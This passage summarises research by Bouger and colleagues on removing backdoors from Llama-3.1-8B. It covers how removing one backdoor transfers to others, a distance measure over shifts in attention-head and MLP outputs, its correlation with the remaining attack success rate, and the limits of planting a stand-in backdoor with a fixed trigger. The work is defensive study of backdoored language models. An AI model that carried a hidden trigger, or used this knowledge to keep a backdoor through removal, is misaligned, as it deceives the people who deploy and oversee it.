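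Removing other kinds of backdoors from Llama-3.1-8B left the fixed-sentence backdoors with an average attack success rate near 100%. Removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the other kinds, so the effect is not equal in both directions.

Bouger and colleagues related this transfer to where in the network the removals changed the activations. For each attention head and MLP c, they measured how far its output moved when a backdoor was removed, on prompts containing the trigger of interest. If d_i(c) is this shift after removing backdoor i, the distance between two removals is

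D = Σ |d_i(c) − d_j(c)|,

summed over all heads and MLPs. Suppose that removing the French backdoor shifts three components by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3. A removal that shifts them by 0.35, 0.1 and 0.25 is at a distance of 0.1, and one that shifts them by 0.05, 0.3 and 0 is at 0.85.

A backdoor's remaining ASR was lower when the distance to its own removal was smaller, with an average rank correlation of 0.93 in Llama-3.1-8B. The ASR tended to stay high until the distance fell below some threshold, then dropped quickly. Some of this correlation is expected, because a model that stops obeying a trigger must process prompts containing it differently. The distance also ignores the direction in which a component's output changes. Still, the result fits the idea that a removal works on an unknown backdoor only if it affects the components that the backdoor uses.

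The stand-in backdoor that a defender plants should resemble the suspected one in both trigger and behaviour. Bouger and colleagues acknowledge that all their triggers have the same form, and that the models may have partly learned to ignore strings of odd words. A planted three-word phrase is therefore a poor guide to a backdoor that responds to a style or topic, and the layers where the planted backdoor can be removed may not be the ones that matter for the attacker's trigger.
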